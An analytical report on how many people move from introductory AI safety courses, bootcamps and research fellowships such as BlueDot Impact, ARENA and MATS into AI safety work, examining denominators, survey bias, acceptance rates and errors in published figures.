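# Conversion and drop-off rates in the AI safety talent pipeline

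## What counts as moving from a course into AI safety work?

AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system acts against its developers' intentions. Technical work includes alignment (making a system do what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour) and control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do). Governance work covers laws, standards and company policy. The jobs are in AI companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits, and they include recruiting, making grants and running programs for the field.

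Much of the training for AI safety jobs happens outside degree courses, in short programs run by nonprofits and student groups. People in the field call the path from beginner to salaried staff a "talent pipeline". Conversion rates measure how well it works. A conversion rate is the share of a specified starting group that reaches a specified later stage within a specified time. Drop-off is the share not found at that stage, which includes people who gave up, people who are still trying and people who could not be traced.

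### The usual stages

Many newcomers begin with a part-time introductory course that teaches the main arguments and research areas. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, for example, takes 30 hours online, over six days or six weeks, in small discussion groups led by an expert. It is free and unpaid. BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. University groups run similar courses. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes an eight-week reading group in which sections of about ten students meet weekly, with dinner provided and no work between meetings. The student group calls this a "fellowship", which is confusing because the word also refers to full-time research programs with a monthly stipend.

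A skills bootcamp is full-time and teaches engineering. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, scheduled its ninth round for 5 October to 6 November 2026 in London, with about 30 places. Over five weeks, the first optional, participants build and train their own transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They also study reinforcement learning, build evaluations and finish with a one-week project. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and meals.

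In a research fellowship, a participant spends some months on a research project under a mentor from the field. Participants start being paid at this stage. The winter 2027 round of MATS, a nonprofit program in Berkeley and London, lasts twelve weeks and pays $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and MATS says more than 80% of those who apply get one. LASR Labs ran a 13-week program in London from July to October 2026 with a stipend of £11,000.

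The last stage is a paid safety role, meaning a salaried job whose main work is AI safety research, governance, or support for either. Even support jobs can pay well. Kairos, a nonprofit that runs training programs and backs university groups, advertised generalist jobs in 2026 at $105,000 to $145,000, and more in the San Francisco Bay Area. Grant recipients are harder to classify and need to be counted separately. BlueDot Impact, for example, offers between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field, so a person can work on safety full-time for a year without an employer.

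People do not always take these steps in order. One respondent to a MATS alumni survey had gone through ARENA after MATS, and another had just finished a different organisation's introductory fellowship. Others skip stages, since MATS invites applications from researchers with no machine learning experience and from policy professionals. A rate "from course to job" therefore covers people who took quite different routes.

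### One cohort, four rates

In a hypothetical cohort, 1,000 people enrol in a course and 600 finish it. The organisers survey the finishers, and 300 answer. Of these, 120 report that they do AI safety work, including 40 who were already doing it before the course. A conversion rate for this cohort could use any of several groups as its denominator, the group of which the percentage is taken.

| Calculation | Rate | What it is a rate of |
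|---|---|---|
| 120 ÷ 300 | 40% | people who answered the survey |
| 120 ÷ 600 | 20% | people who finished |
| 120 ÷ 1,000 | 12% | people who enrolled |
| (120 − 40) ÷ 1,000 | 8% | people who enrolled, counting only those new to the field |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. An organisation could report that 40% of its alumni work in AI safety, while a critic could report 8% for the same alumni.

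The 40% holds for all 600 finishers only if the 300 who didn't answer the survey went into safety work as often as the 300 who did. Because the response rate (the share of people sent a survey who answered it) is only 50%, the 40% depends heavily on that assumption. The 20% counts everyone who didn't answer as outside the field, which makes it the lower of the two worst-case bounds (the values the rate would take if none, or all, of the people who didn't answer had the outcome). The 8% is also a little misleading, because it removes the 40 people who were already in the field from the numerator but not from the denominator. Among people who answered and were not yet in the field, 80 of 260 (31%) moved into it.

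The drop-off rate is even less reliable. The 12% figure implies that 880 of the 1,000 "dropped out", but only 180 of them reported doing something else. The organisers don't know what the other 700 are doing, because 400 never received the survey and 300 did not answer it.

### The choices in real figures

Published rates involve the same choices. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* uses as its denominator the 342 people who were offered places, out of 450 applicants. It found 123 of them working "~full-time" on AI safety about two years later, which is 36% (BlueDot Impact prints 37%). The rate over all 450 applicants would be at least 27%, because nothing is known about the people BlueDot Impact turned away. Offers are a fairly strict denominator for a course, since some people who accept a place never turn up.

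There is no agreed definition of finishing a course, which affects any conversion rate calculated by dividing by the number of people who finished. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants in a later BlueDot Impact course attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. Defining finishers by attendance therefore gives a third more of them than requiring a project, and so a lower conversion rate for the same number of jobs. Drop-off also varies between courses. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group, reported that its policy reading groups ended 2025–26 at about 85% of their starting size and its technical ones at about 50%.

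Denominators can also shrink within a single survey. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the roughly 157 alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of those, 54% had applied for a job and passed the first interview round, and 64% of the people in that group who shared details had accepted an offer. That 64% represents at most about 25 people, so it is not a placement rate for all alumni.

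The conversion rate also depends on what counts as success. In the same MATS survey, 49% of respondents described their current work as "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and another 29% as independent alignment research. MATS added these together and led with 78%. That is a fair estimate of how many still work on the problem, but it is much too high as an estimate of how many have a job, and even the 49% includes interns. Doctoral students are also hard to classify. One respondent was in the first year of graduate school, continuing research from MATS, and LASR Labs mentions safety research within a doctorate among its alumni's outcomes. Whether these cases count as conversions depends on whether the question is about work or salaried posts.

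The labels get vaguer at the early stages. The Georgia Tech group reports more than 15 members "placed in AI safety roles", which it later describes as "paid fellowships & full-time roles", including places at MATS. A student who gets into MATS is therefore an outcome for Georgia Tech but part of the denominator when MATS calculates its own placement rate. According to Longterm Wiki, which summarises other organisations' pages, BlueDot Impact has claimed that 25% of graduates report landing "impactful roles" within six months. This claim is second-hand, and without a definition of "impactful" it is hard to compare with other figures. Clay, who compiled a dataset of fellows' careers, admitted in a forum reply that an earlier set of figures on fellows staying in the field had no formal definition behind it and involved "eyeballing it a bit".

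The time between a program and its follow-up check matters because moving into the field takes time. Kairos used to estimate that the strongest people it supported needed one to three years to start doing useful work in the field, and now estimates five to nine months. The newer estimate covers only perhaps the top tenth of participants in its mentorship program, so a check at six months is probably too early for everyone else. Six months is also awkward for MATS, because a fellow on an extension would still be receiving a stipend then.

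Follow-up periods vary. MATS followed up with participants in one extension phase about five months after it ended in July 2024. Its survey of the first four programs combined people who had left around half a year earlier with people who had left two years earlier in a single percentage. More recently, MATS claimed that "about 80%" of alumni work in AI safety or security, and then, in its announcement for winter 2027, that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 do. The drop does not necessarily mean that outcomes got worse, because the second figure leaves out the newest graduates and the first sets no such cut-off. A longer follow-up period is not always better, because after two years a person has had time to take other courses, to be hired and to leave again, which makes the outcome harder to attribute to any one program.

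The remaining choice is whether to subtract people who were already in the field. BlueDot Impact judged that 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when it accepted them, which leaves a net rise of 105 people, or 31% of the offers. The title of the forum version, *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), includes "5→37%", which is better than giving only the second number. MATS reports its 75% without a starting figure, although some people have already done safety work before they join a research fellowship. Subtracting people who were already in the field still does not give the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the program.

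### Where the numbers come from

Organisers have three sources of data on all this, and each has a different hole in it.

Admissions records cover everyone who applied, including people who would never answer a survey, and they fix the denominator before anyone knows the outcomes. They can also provide a baseline, as when BlueDot Impact took its figure of 18 from the CVs, LinkedIn profiles and career plans that people had sent with their applications. But they contain nothing on what people did after admission, and little on rejected applicants who entered the field another way. Application totals can also overstate the number of people, because some apply more than once. MATS says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied numerous times.

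Alumni surveys are the only source of information on plans, motives and failed job searches. They can also distinguish grants from salaries and record what people think the program did for them. In an unsigned analysis of a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 respondents credited the program with more research or technical skill and 30 with a stronger résumé, which no public profile would show. However, the people who reply may not be representative of all alumni. The same analysis describes its 123 respondents as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and recommends reading the results as an upper bound. Coding decisions also affect the results. The analysis counted blank answers as "no", which lowers some of the rates.

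Researchers can look up a whole cohort through public profiles, mostly on LinkedIn and personal websites, without the alumni's cooperation. Kairos had an AI agent search for its past participants, checked each match by hand, and found around 80 people in full-time roles at what it considers core AI safety organisations. Kairos calls the estimate conservative, and it probably is, since the search would miss anyone with no online presence. But Kairos didn't give the total number of participants, so we can't calculate a conversion rate.

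A search also depends on what people list on their profiles. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an analysis of about 600 fellows, warns that people are much less likely to list the earlier, less competitive programs on LinkedIn than the later ones. This distorts attempts to trace careers backwards. If a researcher at a well-known lab lists a fellowship but not her introductory course, the search will count her as a conversion for the fellowship only. The searcher also has to guess from job titles, since a "research engineer" at an AI company may or may not work on safety.

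For its 2022 course, BlueDot Impact used application forms for the baseline, an alumni survey in January 2024, and a search for signs of "AI safety-motivated work" by each of the 342 participants. This is more than most programs do, but it still involves guesswork. Someone with a bare profile who ignored the survey is counted as not working on safety, while someone with a few relevant blog posts could be counted as working on it nearly full-time.

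## How many people who take an introductory course go on to work in AI safety?

Roughly a third of the people offered a place on one online course in 2022 were working on AI safety two years later, according to BlueDot Impact, which ran the course. This is probably the most complete follow-up of an introductory cohort so far. For the thousands of people who have taken its courses since, BlueDot gives a single percentage without explaining how it was calculated. Student groups tend to publish how many members went on to work in AI safety, but not how many joined in the first place.

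### BlueDot Impact's 2022 cohort

The course, AI Safety Fundamentals: Alignment, was on its second run and used a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. It cost about £440 per student, and BlueDot Impact offered a place to about three in four applicants.

Of the 342 people BlueDot offered a place, it counted 18 as already in the field when they applied and 123 (36%) as working "~full-time" on AI safety two years later. The net gain was 105 people, or 31% of the offers. If all 18 early workers were still in the field in 2024, then 32% of the other 324 people moved into it. BlueDot's breakdown implies that all 18 stayed, because it treats the 105 as individuals and sorts them by what they had written on their applications. It is a little surprising that nobody left in two years, but quite possible with only 18 people.

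The denominator is people offered a place because BlueDot did not know who did the readings or came to the sessions in 2022. Facilitators could report attendance on a form afterwards, but mostly they didn't. The 36% is therefore probably too low for people who actually took the course. BlueDot's June 2024 course, where 67% of participants attended the eighth session, allows a rough guess at the size of the gap. With the same attendance in 2022, about 229 people would have stayed until late in the course. If all 123 had been among them, the rate for those people would be 54%. Both assumptions are shaky. The second could fail because someone who already works in the field might well drop out of a beginners' course they don't need.

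A bigger weakness is that BlueDot doesn't define "~full-time". The 123 could include doctoral students, people living on grants and people in research fellowships, so the number in paid safety roles could be much smaller. BlueDot also doesn't report how many alumni answered the survey, or how many of the 123 it found only by searching online.

Staff also had better information at the start, when they had a recent form from every participant, than two years later, when they relied on whatever they could find. Sparse profiles would lower the count, and staff looking for signs of success in their own students might raise it. Every ten people misjudged change the rate by about three points, so even 30 mistakes in the same direction would leave it between 27% and 45%. "About a third" is therefore a fair description of this cohort, as long as it means people doing the work rather than people with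 a job.

### The claim that 25% land impactful roles

BlueDot Impact claimed on its home page in 2026 that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but gave no definition, sample size, date or method. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 training programs for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), also found no definition, denominator or method for the claim.

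The claim can be read in several ways that give quite different numbers. BlueDot teaches biosecurity as well as AI, so a job in pandemic preparedness might count as impactful. So might a research fellowship, or a year on one of BlueDot's own career transition grants. Most people take a general course on artificial general intelligence (AGI) strategy and then a specialised one, and someone who finishes three courses before finding a job could count once or three times. It is also unclear whether the claim includes people who already had such a role before the course and then moved to another.

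If the 25% comes from a survey, it is probably too high for graduates as a whole, because those with good outcomes are more likely to respond. Longterm Wiki's summary says graduates "report" the figure, which suggests a survey, though that may be the summariser's own word.

The 25% figure also stayed the same while the number of alumni grew. Longterm Wiki recorded it in the spring of 2026 alongside a total of more than 6,000 alumni, and by the autumn BlueDot was claiming more than 10,000. It seems likelier that BlueDot calculated the rate once and didn't update it than that the rate held to the percentage point while the total grew by about two thirds. Many of the newest alumni can't be in the figure, because they finished less than six months ago. If 25% of all 10,000 were in impactful roles, that would be 2,500 people, in a field that BlueDot itself puts at "a few thousand".

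The claim of 25% in six months also looks high next to the 2022 result, a net 31% after two years. For it to be true, the current courses would have to move people into the field much faster than the old one did. That is possible, but it seems more likely that "impactful roles" is a looser category than working nearly full-time on AI safety.

BlueDot Impact made its one other claim about where its alumni work in a 2026 profile on Impactpool, a jobs site. It said it had trained over 7,000 people and that "hundreds" of graduates now worked at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. If "hundreds" means anything from 200 to 900, that is between 3% and 13% of the people trained. The claim leaves out most places where a graduate could do safety work, but it seems to include people who worked at these three organisations before taking a course, and people whose jobs there have nothing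 to do with safety. It therefore can't confirm the 25% or rule it out.

### Why the 2022 result may not apply to 10,000 alumni

The 2022 cohort is only about 3% of BlueDot's alumni and was probably unusual. At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact did no marketing and relied entirely on word of mouth, according to its review of that year. The 2022 participants also applied before the release of ChatGPT, when anyone who had heard of an alignment course probably knew somebody who cared about the subject. Of the 105 people who moved into the field, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted to work in it, and BlueDot credits the course with redirecting most of the other 20. More recent students probably include many more people who are curious about AI but don't plan to change jobs.

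BlueDot's courses have also become shorter and broader. In 2023 a course took about five hours a week for two to three months, or roughly 40 to 65 hours in total. Courses now take 25 to 40 hours, and a student can finish one in a single week. Shorter courses are easier to fit around a job, so signing up takes less commitment. A graduate of the biosecurity course who takes a biosecurity job is a success for BlueDot but not a conversion to AI safety.

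BlueDot expects the conversion rate to be higher for courses after 2022. It describes the 2022 curriculum as a static list of readings with a few open-ended discussion prompts, and says it sent last-minute messages around its network to find enough facilitators. It has since introduced exercises, recruited trained facilitators who each lead several groups, and begun offering grants to people who want to change careers. There are also more safety jobs now. All of this could raise the rate. But if most of the people who converted in 2022 already intended to work in AI safety when they enrolled, then who signs up probably matters more than how good the teaching is.

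Individual help is also harder to give at the current scale. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* describes the organisation as a team of five that trains thousands of people a year and places "the highest-potential people" in jobs. Five people can make introductions for a few dozen promising graduates, perhaps a few hundred, but not for everyone. The rate for a typical graduate in 2026 is probably below the 31% of 2022, though the published figures don't show how far below.

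BlueDot Impact could settle this by repeating the 2022 exercise on a recent cohort, but it doesn't seem to have published such a study. Its blog posts from the first half of 2026 include career stories, such as one about a man who left financial technology for AI safety, and a survey of what employers want. Judging by their titles, none of these posts, or the later ones listed up to November, is a study of what a whole cohort went on to do.

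### How many people finish

BlueDot's early totals are poor evidence of how many people completed its courses, because it had no records of who finished. In the same review of 2023, BlueDot reported that over 2,000 people had "graduated" since 2022, but it was still not tracking attendance at the start of 2023. Later that year, it built a video-call system that logged who came.

The attendance figures from June 2024 are more reliable, but they may not be comparable with results from other courses. BlueDot now breaks up discussion groups with low attendance so that participants always have engaged peers, which should keep more of the committed students on the course.

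Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative kept about 85% of its policy participants but only half of its technical ones. It therefore recommends starting a technical group with 10 to 12 people to end up with five or six, a good number for discussion. Many participants stopped coming or stopped reading altogether while others were extremely engaged, so an average doesn't show how participants behaved.

The organisers now favour in-person groups because it seems easier to keep people engaged that way, but their own data don't clearly support this. The policy course kept far more of its participants than the technical course, even though about 63% of the people accepted for it were online, compared with 38% for the technical one. This is weak evidence, because the policy course had only 43 people and the technical material may be harder, but it does suggest that the online format isn't the main reason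 people leave.

### What student groups report

Georgia Tech is unusual in publishing how many people applied and got in for each course and term. The last column below is the number accepted multiplied by the group's rough retention rates.

| Course, 2025–26 | Applied | Accepted | Still attending at the end (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 29 |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 19 |
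| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 34 |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 18 |
| Total | 359 | about 169 | 100 |

The group's 15 or more placements in paid fellowships and full-time roles equal at least 4% of the applicants, 9% of those accepted, and 15% of those who stayed to the end. The group also reports 50 to 100 active members, and the placements would equal 15% to 30% of that number.

None of these is really a conversion rate, because the group doesn't say that the 15 took that year's course. Some of them almost certainly didn't. The organisers describe three "major success stories", all of which began with personal contact. One student went to dinner with an organiser on a weeknight, was helping to run the group within about a week, and is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Another came to talk about research he was already doing and went on to a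 MATS extension. The third knew an organiser socially. The organisers don't mention the introductory course in any of the three accounts. The 9% could also be too low, since a first-year student who finished the course in the spring may not look for a job for years.

Judging by the names, more than half of the destinations that the group lists are fellowships, such as MATS, so the number in salaried jobs is smaller than 15. The group also calls 2025–26 an outlier year. Groups are more likely to write a long public retrospective after a good year than after a bad one, so the typical student group probably does worse.

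According to the group, graduates of its introductory course generally don't yet meet the standard for programs like MATS, and few professors at Georgia Tech could supervise them. The organisers tried forming teams and mentoring projects themselves, and they expect two of the six projects to produce something publishable. They also asked people to pick a potential mentor from an outside program and try out an idea for a week or two, but nobody continued with a project independently afterwards. About 40 people joined self-study groups modelled on ARENA, and only two of them (about 5%) still work with the group, although some of the others may be working on safety elsewhere.

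A low rate doesn't necessarily worry organisers. Georgia Tech advises other groups to spend their time on a few very motivated members. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit, someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs training bootcamps, said that a program of 15 people is mostly run for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. On this view, the average rate doesn't matter as long as the course finds those three. That is reasonable, but organisers can only test it by following everyone who started.

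### Programs with only half of the fraction

Most other introductory programs publish either how many people start or what they do afterwards, but not both. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre whose teaching materials other courses use, counts 250 students a year at ML4Good and more than 300 in one quarter of 2025 at AI Safety Collab, another training program. Its materials also reach about 150 university students a year, most of them in France. These figures don't show what the students did afterwards.

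Student groups at Harvard and MIT have also tended to count activity. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that the groups paired 20 students with research mentors and that 85 people attended two retreats. These figures don't show whether any of the 20 students still works on AI safety.

Kairos reports that about 80 former participants are in full-time roles, but not how many people it started with. It says it went through all its historical program data, so it must know roughly. Its largest program, SPAR, which pairs people with research mentors, expects to accept well over 500 participants in its latest round, five times as many as when Kairos took it over. The rate would be 8% if about 1,000 people had been through all the Kairos programs, and 4% if 2,000 had. Many of them had probably already taken an introductory course elsewhere, so this wouldn't be a rate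 for complete beginners.

AI Safety Camp, in which small teams work on research projects, commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research and published it in full. For *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research asked participants whether the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and 4 of the 24 who answered (17%) said it had. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. If the camp was pivotal for none of the participants who didn't answer, the rate would be 4 of 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research thought the survey rate was too high and estimated 7.9% instead. It predicted, with 70% confidence, a rate of 5% to 10% for future camps.

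That is far below BlueDot's 31%, but BlueDot's figure counts everyone who moved into the field after the course, while Arb Research was looking for people who moved because of the camp. BlueDot estimates that it redirected about 20 of 342 people, or 6%, which is much closer. The camp is also a later step than a reading group, so its participants were already further along than most people who take an introductory course.

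Some of the missing information is probably in the application records of research fellowships. MATS asked applicants for its summer 2026 round which safety courses, programs and organisations they had been involved with, to test whether the answers predicted which applicants its mentors would rank (*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*). MATS could use the same answers to count how many of its roughly 120 fellows had taken a BlueDot course or belonged to a student group. That would show how much the fellowships depend on introductory courses. It wouldn't give a conversion rate for the courses, because people who took a course and never applied to MATS don't appear in its records.

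## How many applicants win a place in a research training program?

MATS offered a place to 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for its summer 2026 round, or 5.7%. Other full-time programs with published figures mostly accept between 3% and 8% of applicants. Introductory courses are much easier to get into. BlueDot Impact offered a place to about three in four applicants in 2022, and Georgia Tech's student group accepted nearly half of its applicants in 2025–26.

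### The MATS round of summer 2026

The most detailed figures are in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of 31 linked analyses of MATS's application records. It covers the first round in which MATS reviewed all applications centrally. Before that, each "stream", a research group led by one or more mentors, reviewed its own applicants.

| Step | People left | Share of all applicants | Share of the previous step |
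|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Engaged by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The first screen removed only 212 people. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and picked one or more broad research tracks. A language model then filtered out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.

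The second stage removed 1,187 people, the most of any stage and 57% of everyone who ended up without an offer. A language model graded each application against a set of rubrics. On the empirical track, which about three quarters of applicants picked, MATS combined the grades into a single score, weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical skills (machine learning, software engineering and mathematics) and 15% for soft skills. It also lowered the research skills grade of people whose experience was far from what the streams worked on, by 40% in the most distant cases. A physicist with an excellent publication record could score much lower as a result.

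MATS also advanced 14 empirical applicants because they scored in the top tenth on a coding test, and another 133 because the language model had matched them with a particular stream. Streams later ranked 5 of the 14 and 22 of the 133.

In the third stage, applicants could apply to as many streams as they wanted. A stream "engaged" an applicant by sending a work test, arranging an interview or putting the person on its ranked list. Of the 804 applicants at this stage, 285 were not engaged by any stream, and another 330 got a test or an interview but were not ranked. The streams therefore turned down 76% of these applicants. The second stage removed a smaller share, 60%, but nearly twice as many people.

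The 330 probably put in the most work for the least return. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's account of the previous MATS round, reports spending 22 hours on MATS. The applicant got full marks on the coding test, then did a three-hour work test for a mentor they hadn't chosen, and didn't get an offer.

MATS made offers to 126 of the 189 ranked applicants and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Cohort size limits the number of offers but not the number of people a stream can rank, so the 8.6% of applicants who were ranked is the better estimate of how many at least one mentor wanted. The 5.7% who received offers is the share MATS had room for. The 63 people on the waiting list could also serve as a comparison group for measuring the program's effect.

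### How far to trust the MATS analysis

The analysis is unsigned. Its overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 but has no named publisher and isn't on MATS's website. MATS staff, or someone working for them, almost certainly produced the analysis, because it uses records that only MATS would have, including five rounds of applications and mentors' ratings of fellows, and recommends changes for the autumn 2026 round. Stray remarks in the technical notes, such as "Saved to project memory", suggest that an AI agent did much of the work.

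The main counts agree with figures that MATS has published under its own name. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows, which fits 126 offers if a few people declined. Its *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows, or 6.7% of the 1,454 completed applications in the analysis for that round. MATS's own figure for that summer is about 7% of the people who completed every stage. The summer 2026 totals also add up. The 126 offers and 63 people on the waiting list make 189, and removing seven duplicates from the 2,210 completed applications leaves 2,203.

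The written summaries are much less reliable than the tables. According to one summary, streams ranked about 30% of third-stage applicants, but they ranked 189 of 804, which is 23.5%. Another gives the number of people who reached the third stage as about 600, but the table has 804. The 147 people who came in by other routes would explain most of that difference. The summaries also describe compute infrastructure as a track with high pass rates, but its applicants did worse than empirical applicants at every step, and 2.2% of them got an offer, compared with 6.4% of empirical applicants.

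There are similar mistakes in the comparisons between rounds. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share of applicants whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree grew, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35%. The education figures for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so about a quarter of applicants must be missing. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that application data can explain under 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but then lists 8%, 34% and 26% for three rounds.

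A mistake in MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* affects a recommendation. The paper concludes that the coding-test route worked well because streams ranked 5 of the 14 people who advanced that way and none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally. But that lowest-scoring group averaged 0.06, while the people rejected at the same stage averaged 1.78. People who passed on merit can't have scored that far below people who failed, so the group's scores were probably missing or wrongly recorded. The coding-test group had a slightly higher average score than third-stage applicants in general.

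The tables also contain one inconsistency. One lists 638 empirical applicants reaching the third stage and another lists 791, though both show streams ranking 147 of them. The overall counts are still the best available for any program, but recalculating every rate from them is safer than relying on the commentary.

### Is MATS getting harder to get into?

MATS received 1,184 completed applications for its summer 2024 round, 1,454 for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026, increases of 23% and then 52%. The two winter rounds in between received 878 and 1,296, each fewer than the summer round before it.

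On these figures, the acceptance rate fell from 6.7% in summer 2025 to 5.7% in summer 2026, but the drop could come from a change in who was counted as an applicant. MATS has also put its summer 2025 rate at 4.3% of first-stage applicants, which implies that about 2,280 people started the process and about 1,450 finished it. The summer 2026 total of 2,203 includes everyone who submitted the first-stage form, so it is probably fairer to compare it with the 2,280. In that case, the number of applicants hardly changed and the acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 5.7%. The longer trend is clearer, since MATS accepted 33% of applicants in 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone.

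### People who apply again

About 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants, or 569 people, had applied before. Streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers, so returning applicants made up nearly half of everyone ranked.

The streams contributed slightly more to this gap than the earlier stages did, judging by the table in MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* On the empirical track, about 49% of returning applicants reached the third stage, 1.6 times the 31% rate for first-timers. Of the applicants who got that far, streams ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants, 1.8 times the 14.6% rate for first-timers. The paper attributes most of the gap to the early stages and plays down the role of the streams, which its table doesn't support.

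It's hard to know why returning applicants do better, because the form didn't ask which round they had applied to or how far they had got. Some had probably improved. Others may have come close the first time, while people with little chance didn't reapply. Knowing what the form asks for must also help a bit.

MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so a person can apply three times a year. If each application had an independent 5.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one offer in a year would be 1 − 0.943³, or about 16%.

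That calculation assumes every applicant has the same chance, but chances differ. Suppose that 10% of applicants have a 48% chance each time and the other 90% have a 1% chance. The average is still 5.7%, but after three tries only about 11% of the group would have an offer, because most of the strong applicants get in early, leaving mainly people with a 1% chance. A commenter on *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a post by Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, expected a similar skew, with a few applicants each having a good chance and most having almost none.

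In Kairos's SPAR program, people can apply to several projects at once, and each mentor decides separately. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got at least one place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had the same independent chance of success, about half of the last group would have got a place. The actual share is presumably lower because mentors tend to agree about who is strong, though people who apply to ten projects may also put less work into each application.

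Noisy selection and applicants' improvement over time also raise the chance. Application data explained at most about a third of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, so a good applicant can be unlucky once and get in the next time. If two thirds of ranked applicants get an offer whether or not they have applied before, first-timers have about a 4% chance and returning applicants about 10%. Someone who applied three times at those rates would have a 23% chance of at least one offer.

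For someone who applies three times, 16% is a reasonable middle guess at the chance of winning a place, with 11% and 23% as rough alternatives. Most people probably don't apply three times. The four rounds before summer 2026 drew 4,812 completed applications, and 569 returning applicants is a small share of that, even allowing for people who applied more than once.

### Does taking more courses help?

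The last step of the funnel for introductory courses would be whether their graduates do better when they apply to a fellowship. MATS found that the number of earlier AI safety activities an applicant had ticked on the form barely predicted who got ranked. The count had an AUC of 0.525, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had ticked more activities than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counted as half.

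Time involved in AI safety did somewhat better, at 0.597, though only 1,235 applicants gave a usable answer. A question that asked applicants to put AI risks in order, scored against a reference list, did better still, at 0.646. Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants who scored in the top fifth on that question and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth.

This is weak evidence against courses. Someone who ticked one box for a year in a research job may have more experience than someone who ticked three for reading groups. A good course could also improve other parts of the application, such as the research project. In the overview, references from people at AI safety organisations were the type that best predicted selection, and an applicant could meet such a person through a course.

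A fault in the form also makes it hard to count how many fellows came through BlueDot Impact or a student group. Applicants who ticked "research program" got the follow-up questions about courses, and those who ticked the box for courses got the questions about research programs. The program and course names they entered are therefore unreliable unless they ticked both boxes.

### ARENA and other programs

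ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth round, in May and June 2026, up from about 370 for the previous round. Its report gives two numbers for how many people it chose. The summary lists 30 offers, while the section on selection says ARENA selected 35 people, 8 of whom couldn't attend, which matches the 27 who started. Perhaps ARENA made 30 offers at first and added more as people withdrew. One person left partway through, and 26 finished.

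ARENA selected 35 people, or 6.1% of applicants, but 8 of them withdrew because of "personal circumstances", so only 4.7% of applicants started. That is a lot of withdrawals for a program that covers travel and housing, and a published acceptance rate would not normally show them. In the previous round, 29 people took part, or about 8% of applicants. ARENA became harder to get into because applications rose by about half while the number of places stayed roughly the same.

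ARENA selects participants with an application form, a coding test and an interview. It looks for Python skills and people likely to work on safety rather than on AI in general. It advertises mostly in places that people interested in AI safety already read, so its applicants are not a cross-section of programmers. Eight of the 26 finishers came from AI safety jobs, independent research or other fellowships, so for them ARENA wasn't a step between an introductory course and a research fellowship.

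| Program | Applicants | Chosen or admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 fellows | 6.7% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |
| ARENA, seventh round | about 370 | 29 participants | about 8% |
| ARENA, eighth round | 571 | 35 selected | 6.1% |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, PhD fellowship, 2026 | 240 | 14 fellows | 5.8% |
| Pivotal, typical round | not published | not published | about 3% |

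The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that applications rose 35% from the year before. The fellowship funds doctoral students, which largely rules out people without a doctoral place, so the 5.8% isn't directly comparable with the others.

In April 2026, Pivotal estimated that its own rate was typically around 3% and that similar programs' rates were 1–5%. The three 2026 rates in the table that come from actual counts are all slightly above that range. In a reply to the commenter, Pivotal guessed that rates across the field had stayed roughly constant for about two years because programs had grown along with interest, giving its own growth from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025 as an example. ARENA's latest round doesn't fit that guess, and the MATS figures fit only if the rate didn't fall much in 2026.

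ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, has no official acceptance rate. Its *About the Fellowship* says it invites about the top 20% of applicants to a first interview, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* says it plans to take 30 to 35 fellows in winter 2027. The applicant who wrote about applying to MATS had heard that only about 1% of ERA's applicants got an offer in an earlier round. With 30 places, that would mean roughly 3,000 applications, more than MATS received in summer 2026. That is possible but unconfirmed, because ERA has not published its total.

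### Why the rates can't be added

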